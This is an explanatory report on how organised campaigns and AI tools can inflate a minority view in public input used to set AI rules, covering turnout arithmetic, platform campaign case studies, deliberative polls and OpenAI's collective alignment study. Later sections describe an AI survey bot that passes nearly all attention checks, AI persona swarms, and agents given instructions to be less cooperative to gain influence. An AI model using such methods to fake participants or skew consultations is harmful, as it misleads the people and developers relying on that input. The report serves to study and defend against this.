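# Coordinated Amplification of Genuine Opinions in Public Input on AI Values

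## How a view held by few people can dominate public input

AI developers and governments now ask the public how AI systems should behave, and they use the answers to write rules. These rules may be a government policy or a constitution, which is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or steer a model. Any procedure that gathers many people's views for this purpose is a collective input process. Its authority depends on the claim that its participants represent a particular group, such as the users of a product or the adults of a country.

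An organised group can make public input unrepresentative without lying. Suppose a small share of the population holds some view about AI, and an organisation gets many of those people to take part, or gets each of them to repeat the view. Every participant is real and means what they write, but the view is far more common in the input than in the population. Coordinated amplification is organised effort that gives a sincerely held view a larger share of the input than its share of the relevant population. The outcome is capture if this effort changes the rules adopted and the people running the process still present those rules as the wishes of the wider population.

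### The processes at issue

In statement voting, people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own for others to vote on. The best-known tool is Polis, open-source software that groups participants by their voting patterns and reports where the groups agree. For an AI constitution, statement voting produces candidate principles and the level of support for each. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles drawn from such a vote.

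In a recruited survey, the organiser selects who answers. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. The company turned disagreements into proposed changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then adopted some and set others aside.

In a deliberative poll, organisers question a random sample of people, give them briefing material and time to discuss the issue in moderated small groups, and then ask the same questions again. For an AI policy, this gives an estimate of what the population would think after considering it.

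Bridging-based ranking orders submissions by their support among people who usually disagree, rather than by total support. X uses it to decide which Community Notes to show under posts. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) credits such ranking with revealing unexpected common ground. Applied to AI rules, it produces a shortlist of principles that opposing camps can accept.

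Public comment is the oldest of these procedures. A government body publishes a proposal and invites anyone to write in, as the UK government did on copyright and AI. Officials get a written record of arguments, evidence and objections to weigh before they settle the policy.

### Four questions about the participants

People who doubt a result often ask whether the input was "fake". That word runs together four questions with different answers and different remedies:

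1. Is each participant a real person who knowingly took part?
2. Is the opinion sincere?
3. Did participants form and submit their input independently, or did they follow a common prompt?
4. Is the set of participants representative of the population for which the organisers claim to speak?

The largest scandal in public comment was mostly about the first question. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its repeal of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content alike. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. One college student sent about 7.7 million using software and invented identities, according to The Daily Beast. Another 8.5 million used real people's names and personal details without their consent,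 Law & Crime reported. Checking that each named person exists would catch the student's comments but miss the 8.5 million sent in real people's names.

Organised supporters sit elsewhere on the grid. The table adds ordinary volunteers, whom nobody organised, for comparison.

| Source of the input | Real participant? | Sincere? | Independent? | Representative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | No | No | No | No |
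| Fake personas run by a person | No | At most the operator's own view | No | No |
| Comments filed in other people's names | The person exists but did not take part | Unknown | No | No |
| Organised real supporters | Yes | Yes | Often not | Not if they turn out at a higher rate |
| Unorganised volunteers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

The third and fourth questions can have different answers. Suppose every supporter of a proposal in a properly drawn random sample pastes in the same paragraph from a campaign's website. These template responses fail the test of independence, but the number of supporters in the sample is still a fair guide to their number in the population. A campaign might instead only tell its members that a consultation is open and leave them to write what they already think. Their opinions are then independent in content, but the turnout is still lopsided.

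AI makes the third question harder to answer from the text alone. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe "cyborg propaganda", in which a central organiser sends an instruction, an AI model writes a different message for each supporter in that supporter's own style, and verified people post the results. They compare it with botnets, troll farms (where people operate fake personas) and grassroots action. In their account, the audience correctly believes that the posters are human but is mistaken about where the messages come from and how independent they are. This is coordinated amplification, as this report uses the term, when the posters agree with the message. If they have no view of their own and post for a reward, the messages are also insincere.

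Real people can also be insincere without AI. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancelled, which inflated the expected attendance. Facebook's head of security said its rule on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" would not have covered such a campaign, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook users. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show how much such decisions depend on a platform's definition. Facebook's definition at the time centred on fake accounts, so it mostly addressed the first of the four questions. The paper uses "coordinated authentic behavior" for joint action by people who are open about who they are, and treats its harmfulness as a separate matter.

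Representativeness depends on whom the organisers claim to speak for. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed a collection of Polis conversations, the largest of which had 33,547 participants. Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, used that conversation to ask its early supporters what the movement should stand for. Supporters were the right people to ask for that purpose, but their votes would be very weak evidence of what Germans in general think, however many people voted.

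### The turnout arithmetic

Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 adults, or 20,000 people, hold a view. A campaign gets 10% of them, or 2,000, to take part in an open process. Nobody organises the other 980,000 adults, and 0.2% of them, or 1,960, take part. People who hold the view now make up 50.5% of participants. Nobody has made a false statement, and a press release saying that most participants favoured the view would be accurate.

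The general rule is easiest to see in odds, meaning holders of the view divided by everyone else:

odds in the input = odds in the population × (supporters' turnout ÷ everyone else's turnout)

In the example, the odds of supporters to other people are 1 to 49 in the population, and supporters are 50 times as likely to take part, so the odds in the input are 50 to 49. The size of the population and the absolute level of turnout don't affect this result. A view held by 2% of people reaches a majority of the input once its supporters are more than 49 times as likely to take part as other people. A ratio that high is plausible because few people answer an open consultation unless someone asks them to.

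Changing one rate at a time gives the following.

| Change | Supporters taking part | Others taking part | View's share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,960 | 50.5% |
| Supporters' turnout falls to 5% | 1,000 | 1,960 | 33.8% |
| Supporters' turnout rises to 20% | 4,000 | 1,960 | 67.1% |
| Others' turnout rises to 0.4% | 2,000 | 3,920 | 33.8% |
| Others' turnout rises to 2% | 2,000 | 19,600 | 9.3% |
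| Others' turnout rises to 10% | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2.0% |
| True share of the view rises to 4% | 4,000 | 1,920 | 67.6% |

Doubling one group's turnout has exactly the same effect on the result as halving the other's. In percentage points, though, a rise of only 0.2 points among everyone else has the same effect as a fall of 5 points among supporters. Low general turnout is therefore the main weakness of an open process. The table also shows that an organiser gains more per person by mobilising supporters than by persuading others, since bringing in 2,000 more existing supporters moves the result about as far as converting 20,000 people to the view.

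Many real processes are small enough for a modest group to outnumber the other participants. Gelauff found a median of 332 participants across 119 Polis conversations. If 2% of an ordinary crowd of that size held the view, about 320 additional supporters, or 1.6% of the 20,000 in the example, would give it a majority. The convener (the person or body running the conversation) has a large influence on whether this happens because, as Gelauff notes, conveners effectively decide who gets to know about the conversation.

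Statisticians have an exact expression for the damage. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out a result by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, under which the error of a raw average is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of the view in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and holding the view. With the numbers above, f is 0.396%, which makes the middle term about 15.9, while σ is 0.14 and ρ is about 0.22. The product of the three terms is 0.485, the gap between the true 2% and the reported 50.5%. The gap is this large even though a correlation of 0.22 would be considered weak in many fields. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 0.001 in a population of a million.

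Meng also converts such an error into the size of the random sample whose squared error would be just as large on average. In this example, that size is 0.08 of a person, so asking one adult picked at random would be a better way to estimate how common the view is than counting all 3,960 submissions.

Collecting more responses does not correct an estimate if the same views remain just as overrepresented. The textbook margin of error for 3,960 responses is about plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. In a country ten times as large, with the same rates, the margin would shrink to half a point, but the estimate would still be wrong by 48.5 points. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on polling for the 2024 US presidential election, shows mathematically that when the sampled fraction and the correlation stay fixed, the error relative to the stated uncertainty grows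 with the square root of the sample size. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents it in very large surveys, where small biases in who responded led to wrong estimates with narrow margins of error. The same study notes that small surveys can be just as far off, although their wider margins give some warning.

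A small group can dominate public input without an organised campaign. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) observes that a small group of dedicated voters often decides online polls while most of those entitled to vote stay away. Goldberg and colleagues make a similar point about platforms built to maximise engagement, where small groups of extreme users can come to dominate because they are willing to engage more. This self-selection already makes turnout unequal. An organiser widens the gap and can concentrate the extra turnout on a single question in a particular week.

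The arithmetic also assumes that each participant counts once, but some processes give more weight to people who say more. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent simulated people in 5,947 group discussions about dividing an AI safety budget. The final budget was closer to a simulated person's preference when their agent had instructions to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and also when it spoke later. The size of the effect may not carry over to real people, but a campaign could distribute such instructions as easily as it distributes a link. Each of its members would then have more influence, in addition to the advantage of their higher turnout.

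### Estimating how common a view is, and collecting arguments

How much this matters depends on why the organisers want the input. They may want to estimate prevalence, meaning the share of a population that holds a view. Or they may want arguments, including objections, facts and experiences that the drafters of a rule had not thought of. Huang and colleagues trace a similar contrast to two schools of democratic theory, social choice theory, which adds up preferences, and deliberative theory, which weighs arguments in discussion. They present tools like Polis as an attempt to combine the strengths of both. With such tools, organisers can easily read the same submission both as evidence of prevalence and as an argument.

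Suppose 2,000 people send in the same comment, objecting that a draft rule requiring chatbots to refuse all medical questions would leave people in remote areas with nobody to ask at night. For the reasons above, anyone using the comments to estimate how common this view is will get a badly wrong answer. Someone collecting arguments needs only one copy, because the other 1,999 make the objection neither stronger nor weaker. If some senders add that they live four hours from a clinic, those additions are new material and worth reading. A collection of arguments has to be complete but not proportionate to the population, so the main risk is that some group's objection never arrives.

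An essay published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, argues that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of public views and preferences, and cites the more than 4 million comments on the Environmental Protection Agency's 2014 Clean Power Plan. If 2,000 verified people write in, at least 2,000 people hold the view and cared enough to act, which an official may reasonably want to know. In the example, that is at least 0.2% of adults, but officials can't tell from the count how much larger the share is, or how many people hold the opposite view and didn't write in.

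Repetition can still make it harder to collect arguments, because it uses up people's attention. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding US rulemakings, and a distinctive objection is easier to miss among a million comments. Goldberg and colleagues note that in large votes on statements, near-identical statements waste participants' time and spread the votes too thinly.

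The two uses also interfere with each other wherever votes decide which arguments people see. In a typical Polis conversation, participants see fewer than half of the statements, and the software chooses each one using a weight that depends on earlier votes. Gelauff worked through the formula, which applied from 2018 to March 2025 and again from July 2026. If two statements with ten votes each divide the opinion groups equally, one with only agree votes gets 121 times the weight of one with only disagree votes. Ten campaign supporters who vote early could therefore keep an opposing argument from most later participants.

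## What campaigns by real users have looked like on online platforms

Some of the most detailed evidence of how organisers direct real supporters comes from social media, where outsiders can count the posts and sometimes get hold of the instructions.

### Apps that give supporters tasks

Volunteers used the smartphone app Act.IL to promote Israel online from 2017 to 2022. The Israeli university IDC Herzliya and the US advocacy group Israeli-American Council ran it as a joint venture, with $1.1 million in funding for 2017 and 2018. The app listed "missions", such as liking a comment, retweeting a post or reporting a hostile one to moderators. Users recorded their own completed missions and earned points and badges. Internal documents describe a "no-logo" strategy of not showing who had made the material, so that people who weren't already pro-Israel would look at it without bias.

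These details come from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) report *How a “Political Astroturfing” App Coordinates Pro-Israel Influence Operations* (2019), the first independent measurement of the app's effect. (Astroturfing means passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous public support.) DFRLab monitored the app during two days of fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2019. On the second day, the organisers emailed their roughly 17,500 registered users a link to a page of tasks. The page received about 300 visits.

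Five of the tasks were to like and retweet particular tweets. The accounts that posted them had between 2 and 125 followers, so the tweets would normally have attracted almost no attention. The five tweets drew 59 retweets from 28 accounts, two of which appeared to belong to Act.IL's chief executive and chief operating officer. The average was about 12 retweets per tweet, equivalent to 0.07% of registered users. This was one test on one afternoon, but the fighting was the most serious since 2014, so supporters should have been unusually easy to mobilise.

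A year earlier, the app seems to have done better on Facebook. After Israeli forces killed 60 Palestinians at the Gaza border, The Forward's *Pro-Israel Crowd Sourcing App Targets Media Over Gaza Bloodshed* reported that comments the app had directed users to like were the top comments on more than a dozen posts by major news outlets. Some of these comments might have reached the top without help. The two results are compatible, since a few dozen likes may be enough to put a comment first under a news story, while a dozen retweets have little effect among millions of tweets.

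Act.IL's organisers closed the app in 2022 but planned to keep sending daily calls to action through social media, according to Israellycool (2022), a pro-Israel blog. The American Conservative's *Israel Relaunches, Rebrands Online Propaganda Campaign* describes a successor, RiseApp, whose operators want to mobilise Act.IL's database of more than 40,000 users.

A volunteer group of Israeli technology workers built a simpler tool, Words of Iron, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Its founder called it a joint initiative with several government offices. Users chose a post from a list, and the website supplied a ready-made reply. On X, they only had to press the publish button. DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) tracked the hashtag the tool added to its replies. Over five months, more than 5,000 accounts used the hashtag over 40,000 times,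 but activity peaked on launch day and fell quickly. In one two-week period, more than 600 accounts posted the same sentence over 1,400 times.

It is unclear how many of these accounts belonged to separate people. DFRLab found at least 200 created since the attack, some minutes apart, as well as clearly real users such as Israel's deputy consul in Miami. A campaign aimed at real supporters can therefore include fake participants. Opponents can also use a campaign's public task list against it. Guy Christensen, a pro-Palestinian influencer, asked his TikTok followers to report the posts that Words of Iron listed for support and to support those it listed for reporting.

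### Campaign software for sale

Political campaigns now buy similar tools, although most of the public information about them comes from the sellers. Greenfly supplies campaigns with software for sending content to supporters, who share it from their own accounts. The company tells customers in *Maximize Organic Reach on Social Media With Advocacy for Political Campaigns* that advocates need "specific instructions, the right messages" and the right media to share. It also encourages supporters to add their own story and commentary, which makes their posts less uniform than copied replies.

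Greenfly's *The Biden for President Campaign Launches First-of-Its-Kind Digital Ambassador Program* reports that Joe Biden's 2020 presidential campaign used the software with thousands of supporters, and that more than 80% of its surrogates shared content. Surrogates speak publicly for a candidate, so they were already committed to helping. The 80% also includes surrogates who shared anything at all, whereas Act.IL's 0.07% is the response to a single request to everyone who had ever registered.

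DemCast, a progressive US organisation, gave 23,000 volunteers graphics and hashtags in support of a voting rights bill, the For the People Act, and claimed a billion impressions in *Volunteer-driven social media campaign generates a billion impressions* (2021). The audience could be far smaller than a billion, because an impression is one display of a post and a person who scrolls past fifty posts counts fifty times.

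Some vendors help companies direct campaigns at government. Stagwell's *Targeted Victory Modernizes Advocacy for the AI Era* advertises an AI system that identifies people who are engaging with political content and connects them with their representatives. It is meant for companies that need to mobilise local support on legislation in under 24 hours. Such a campaign resembles a public consultation more than a hashtag campaign does, because the messages go to the people who make the decision.

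### Cyborg propaganda

DFRLab could trace Words of Iron because hundreds of accounts posted the same words. Cyborg propaganda removes that clue by having an AI model reword a central message for each supporter. In the full version that Kunst and colleagues describe, software also monitors what people are saying about an issue, and AI may help the organiser draft the instruction. The model bases each message on the supporter's background and past posts, and supporters may earn points or money for approving and posting it. The software then measures the response, and the organiser adjusts the next instruction.

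Earlier campaigns had to choose between posting in large numbers and hiding their coordination, because posting in large numbers required templates, which were easy to spot. Kunst and colleagues argue that AI can vary posts with almost no effort, so the main limit is how many willing people a campaign can find. Campaigns then have a reason to ask each supporter about friends and neighbours who might also join.

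The evidence for this arrangement is uneven.

| Element | Basis |
|---|---|
| A central tool gives tasks to real supporters | Documented use of Act.IL and Words of Iron |
| An AI model writes a different comment for each user | Investigative reporting on LogiVote |
| Users report the political leanings of people they know | Investigative reporting by Canada's National Observer |
| Messages imitate each user's own style | Inference from research on language models |
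| The system learns from responses and improves its messages | Argument about what such systems can do |
| Observers can't tell the campaign from spontaneous opinion | Argument, with no field test |

The closest documented match is LogiVote, a tool that generates unique comments for supporters to post on their own accounts. Its makers market it to parties across the political spectrum. Kunst and colleagues report confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, citing an investigation by Rory White for Canada's National Observer. They call this independent evidence, but White co-wrote their paper. The client list shows that campaigns want the product, but not how many supporters posted its comments or whether many people read them.

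The claim about imitating a user's style is weaker. Kunst and colleagues themselves cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that language models still struggled to imitate everyday writers. Newer models may do better, and a campaign might not need close imitation, because messages only have to differ from one another to evade a search for duplicates.

Such tools could also help people who sincerely hold a view but lack the time, confidence or language skills to express it well, and activists without money, who may go unheard unless they act together. Kunst and colleagues take this argument seriously, but say it holds only if poorly funded groups can get the same tools, supporters can see who is behind an instruction and can really change the text, and the operator is publicly accountable. They conclude that the commercial systems meet none of these conditions. This seems too sweeping for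 products known mainly through their marketing, particularly as Greenfly invites supporters to add their own words.

### The "Stop the Steal" groups

The "Stop the Steal" groups on Facebook grew much larger without a special app. They spread the false claim that fraud had cost Donald Trump the 2020 US presidential election, and some of their organisers also organised the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A 2021 report by an internal Facebook team examined how the groups had grown, and BuzzFeed News published it in full.

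Of the people who joined Stop the Steal groups on Facebook, 67% came through invitations, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of those invitations. If people accepted these at the average rate, those inviters brought in about a fifth of all members. In the leading group, 137 "super-inviters" had each invited about 500 people, and 88 of them administered other Stop the Steal groups. Facebook already capped invitations at 100 per person per day and added a temporary hourly limit for some new groups, but the groups still grew substantially.

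The movement also had genuine popular support. A third of members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people. A small core of organisers and many ordinary enthusiasts were active in the same groups, and the membership total does not show how much each contributed.

The team found that most of the groups' administrators were "authentic", though it suspected that 125 of the super-inviters had hidden where they lived. "We have little policy around coordinated authentic harm," it wrote. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reported that Facebook's emphasis on fake accounts hindered the company when real people were involved. The team based its judgement on the hate speech and incitement that accompanied the groups' growth. It did not treat coordination as harmful in itself, noting that democratic movements and advertisers also recruit rapidly.

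### How few people produce most political content

A small share of users can post most of the political content on a platform even when nobody is known to have organised them. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter between August and November 2020. It found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites, and 11,199, or 1.7%, posted 80% of the other political news. Counting shared links to judge voters' concerns would therefore mostly measure the concerns of that 1.7%.

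The 2,107 "supersharers" had an average age of 58, 17 years above the average for the whole sample, and 64% were registered Republicans. They posted about 16 links to political news a day, compared with 0.3 for the average voter in the sample. The researchers estimated that at most 7% were bots. Three-quarters of the supersharers' posts were retweets, and persistence most likely explains how much they posted. The study is evidence of how much a few real people can post. Their motives are unknown, and the study does not establish whether anyone coordinated them.

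### Campaigns with invented people

Campaigns can also use AI agents in place of real users. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these personas across several platforms and make a position appear to have independent support in many communities. The article, published in *Science*, presents much of this as a projection.

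Known cases are less advanced. In August 2024, hundreds of X accounts claimed to have attended a political rally in Kirkland Lake, a small Canadian town. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network concluded in *August 3 Bot Activity on X Related to Rally in Kirkland Lake* that one actor had probably used new bot accounts and a poor or badly prompted language model. Very few Canadians saw the original posts.

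Nearly 400 pages of leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, uncovered by Vanderbilt University researchers, describe a more ambitious system (Vanderbilt University, 2025). According to Lawfare, a national security publication that interviewed the researchers, the system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Lawfare also reports that GoLaxy's operations targeted Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. Kunst and colleagues list GoLaxy among the tools that extend Act.IL's model, but a system that generates its own personas is closer to a swarm because no real supporter has to approve the posts.

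In a collective input process, a reliable check that each participant is one real person would keep out a swarm but admit every supporter in a cyborg campaign.

### Visibility and changed opinions

Researchers know much more about who could see these campaigns than about whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. Two studies, for example, looked at exposure but did not measure opinions. DFRLab estimated that posts with the Words of Iron hashtag reached about 1.63 million users. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 5.2% of the voters in their sample followed a supersharer, and that supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

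Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran with fake personas around the 2016 US election. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This result is a reason to doubt that volume alone persuades people, but it may not apply to messages from friends. Kunst and colleagues hypothesize that such messages could remain persuasive even when readers know that AI wrote them.

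Evidence of persuasion is stronger in the laboratory. Schroeder and colleagues note that text from language models has shifted even deep-seated beliefs in experiments. But participants normally read what the researchers show them, while most people on social media may never see a campaign's posts or may scroll past them. Kunst and colleagues accept that the evidence on influence operations is contested, so they base their argument for regulation on the risk rather than on proof that any campaign has worked.

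### Consequences for public input on AI

A campaign aimed at a collective input process can affect the result without persuading anyone if the AI developer counts its votes or includes its comments in a summary. A social media campaign, by contrast, has to reach other people and affect what they believe.

Suppose 332 people, the median number of participants in the Polis conversations Gelauff studied, are evenly split on a proposed principle for a chatbot. If 28 campaign supporters join and vote for it (the number of accounts that retweeted for Act.IL), support rises from 50% to 54%, even though none of the original participants has changed their vote. If 600 join (roughly the number of accounts that posted the same Words of Iron reply), support rises to 82%. So a campaign that was negligible on Twitter could decide a close vote in a small process, and one that faded within weeks could dominate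 the result.

A large process is harder to sway. The earlier example with a million adults assumed that a campaign could get 10% of the people who held a view to take part, but Act.IL's 28 accounts were 0.16% of its registered users. If a campaign recruited that share of supporters, on top of the 0.2% who would have taken part anyway, a view held by 2% of adults would make up about 3.5% of the input instead of 50.5%. More supporters might take part in a consultation that stays open for weeks, although writing a comment takes more effort than retweeting.

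Staff who receive 600 identical written comments can easily see that they contain one argument. But if an AI model has reworded each comment, it may look as if 600 people reached that argument independently, and a summary may give it more space even when nobody is counting votes.

Limiting each person to one vote would stop a supersharer from adding to the total sixteen times a day, but it would not limit super-inviters, whose influence comes from the number of other people they bring. The 137 super-inviters in the leading Stop the Steal group invited about 68,500 people, assuming no two invited the same person. If half that many people joined a vote on AI principles, they would outnumber the 33,547 participants in the largest conversation that Gelauff examined.

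## Choosing participants and arguments: open calls, recruited panels and deliberative polls

A campaign that recruits people one at a time, as the Facebook super-inviters did, works only if the convener's method of choosing participants lets those recruits join.

In an open call, anyone who hears about the process may take part. For a quota sample, a survey company recruits people from a panel (a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for money) until it has the right numbers by age, sex, education and other traits. Anthropic used a recruited sample for its experimental constitution. In random selection with stratification, the convener draws names or addresses by lot, invites those people, and then draws again from those who accept so that the final group matches the population on chosen traits. Citizens' assemblies, which bring ordinary people together to discuss a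 policy and make recommendations, usually fill their seats this way.

A campaign can influence different steps in each.

| Step | Open call | Quota sample from a panel | Random selection with stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing of it | Yes, by sending supporters the link | Only through supporters who belong to the panel | No, the convener draws the names |
| Accepting | Yes | Slightly, since panel members often learn the topic late | Yes, among the people invited |
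| Dropping out | Yes | Yes, but a short survey gives little time for it | Yes, especially over several sessions |
| Misreporting traits | Pointless unless the convener weights or filters by trait | Yes, to fit an open quota | Yes, to improve the odds in the second draw |

Random invitations take away a campaign's biggest advantage, choosing whom to tell, but turnout can still be unequal. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual acceptance rate at 2% to 5%. Suppose a convener invites 10,000 adults, of whom 200 (2%) hold the campaign's view, and 3% of the others accept. If the campaign has told its supporters to look out for the letter and 30% of the 200 accept, they make up 17% of the volunteers. Even if all 200 accepted, they would make up only 40%, whereas the same view reached a majority in the earlier open call when just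 10% of its holders took part.

The second draw corrects the mix of ages and education levels among volunteers, but not the mix of opinions, because a view can have keen supporters in every age group. A convener could add a quota for an opinion if a good survey has measured how common that opinion is in the population, but volunteers would then have a reason to hide what they think.

Dropping out matters in the same way. If 320 people are evenly split and 32 from one side leave before the final vote, the other side wins by 56% to 44%. A boycott by opponents therefore shifts the result as effectively as mobilising supporters does, and a convener who checks only who arrived on the first day will miss the boycott.

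### False traits and AI respondents

Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie about their background. Suppose an assembly has 100 seats and reserves 20 for people without school qualifications, who make up a fifth of the population but only 50 of the 1,000 volunteers. Each of those 50 has a 40% chance of a seat, while everyone else has a chance of about 8%. A volunteer with qualifications who claims to have none raises their own chance almost fivefold. If 50 campaign supporters all do this, they can expect 10 seats instead of 4, and the people who really have no qualifications can expect 10 instead of 20.

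Real selection algorithms balance many traits at once, which can increase the benefit of lying. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) found that Leximin, a widely used algorithm, is highly manipulable. Leximin makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This is fair to honest volunteers with rare combinations of traits, but it also rewards anyone who pretends to have one.

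A proposed family of selection algorithms has a setting p, under which the most a volunteer can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/p), where n is the number of volunteers. With p = 2, quadrupling the number of volunteers halves this bound. As p grows, the rate approaches 1/n, the best that any algorithm can achieve. Tests on eight real datasets agreed with the theory. These results cover how much a volunteer could gain by lying, not how often volunteers lie. Organizers can prevent some lies by checking ages or addresses against official records, but no such records exist for attitudes.

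A newer problem with online panels is that a respondent may not be a person. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built a program that answers surveys as an invented person, keeps a record of its earlier answers and writes in a style suited to that person's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch careless or automated answers. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. At about five cents per response, the most expensive reversal would have cost $2.60.

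The experiment shows that the usual checks fail, but not what share of panel members already use AI. Coordinated amplification could occur if one sincere supporter ran the program under many panel accounts, or if real panel members let a campaign's software answer for them. Quotas don't prevent this, because the program can be set to report whatever traits the survey company still needs.

### A deliberative poll, step by step

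A live discussion is harder to automate than a questionnaire, and it also gives people a chance to learn about the subject before they answer. A deliberative poll runs as follows:

1. The convener draws a stratified random sample and sets up a control group, whose members answer the surveys but do not deliberate.
2. Both groups answer a first survey.
3. Participants receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal.
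4. They discuss the proposals in moderated small groups and agree on questions, which they put to a panel of experts who disagree with each other.
5. Both groups answer the same survey again.

The change among participants, minus any change in the control group, is the estimated effect of deliberation.

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI wearables, mainly glasses, with 319 participants from the United States. An AI-assisted video platform moderated the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, nudging quiet people to speak and intervening when someone was uncivil (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). A determined advocate therefore can't simply keep talking, but can still be the best-prepared person in the group.

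Agreement that users should control when the glasses record rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically select what to capture rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. The share with no opinion on that proposal fell by 9.4 points, equal to just over half of the net rise in opposition. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%.

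The proportion of participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the proportion who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

The control group can help reveal whether a campaign got its supporters into the event. Before the event, participants and the control group had similar demographics and gave similar ratings to all but two of the proposals. If supporters of some view had accepted the invitation in unusual numbers, a gap should have appeared in these comparisons. The check is limited because people in the control group also agreed to answer surveys and may differ from those who refuse to take part in anything. The lab's report also compares the groups only before the event, so some of the changes in opinion could come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

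People who join a deliberative poll on a campaign's behalf will probably give the same answers in the surveys before and after the discussion. They therefore distort the level of support more than the change in it, unless they persuade the rest of their group.

In another forum that month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries they preferred agents that adapt to their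 culture by asking them rather than guessing from their location or language.

Deliberation is expensive, so the groups are small. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Even with perfect random sampling, the margin of error for 52 people is about 14 percentage points. Seven campaign supporters would make up 13% of the Colorado group, compared with 2% of the wearables forum.

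AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf might make larger groups affordable. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people tried such agents and rated them useful and fair, though most would rather have taken part themselves. A handful of planted supporters would have less influence in a larger group, but instructions could still give an agent extra influence, as discussed earlier.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

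For its August 2025 study, OpenAI wanted reactions to specific answers rather than a considered judgement on a policy. About a third of the roughly 1,000 recruits lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each prompt. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to represent different opinions about how a model should respond.

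OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec by building a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that used the document to rank the same four answers. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

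The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the document. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the text. If the figure counts pairs of answers ranked in the same order, two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs by chance.

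OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher caught points that the automated method missed, including that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

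Every proposal then went through internal review. Staff weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data could not reveal, such as the possibility that a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Changes to the most authoritative rules were the least likely to succeed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording was what they meant.

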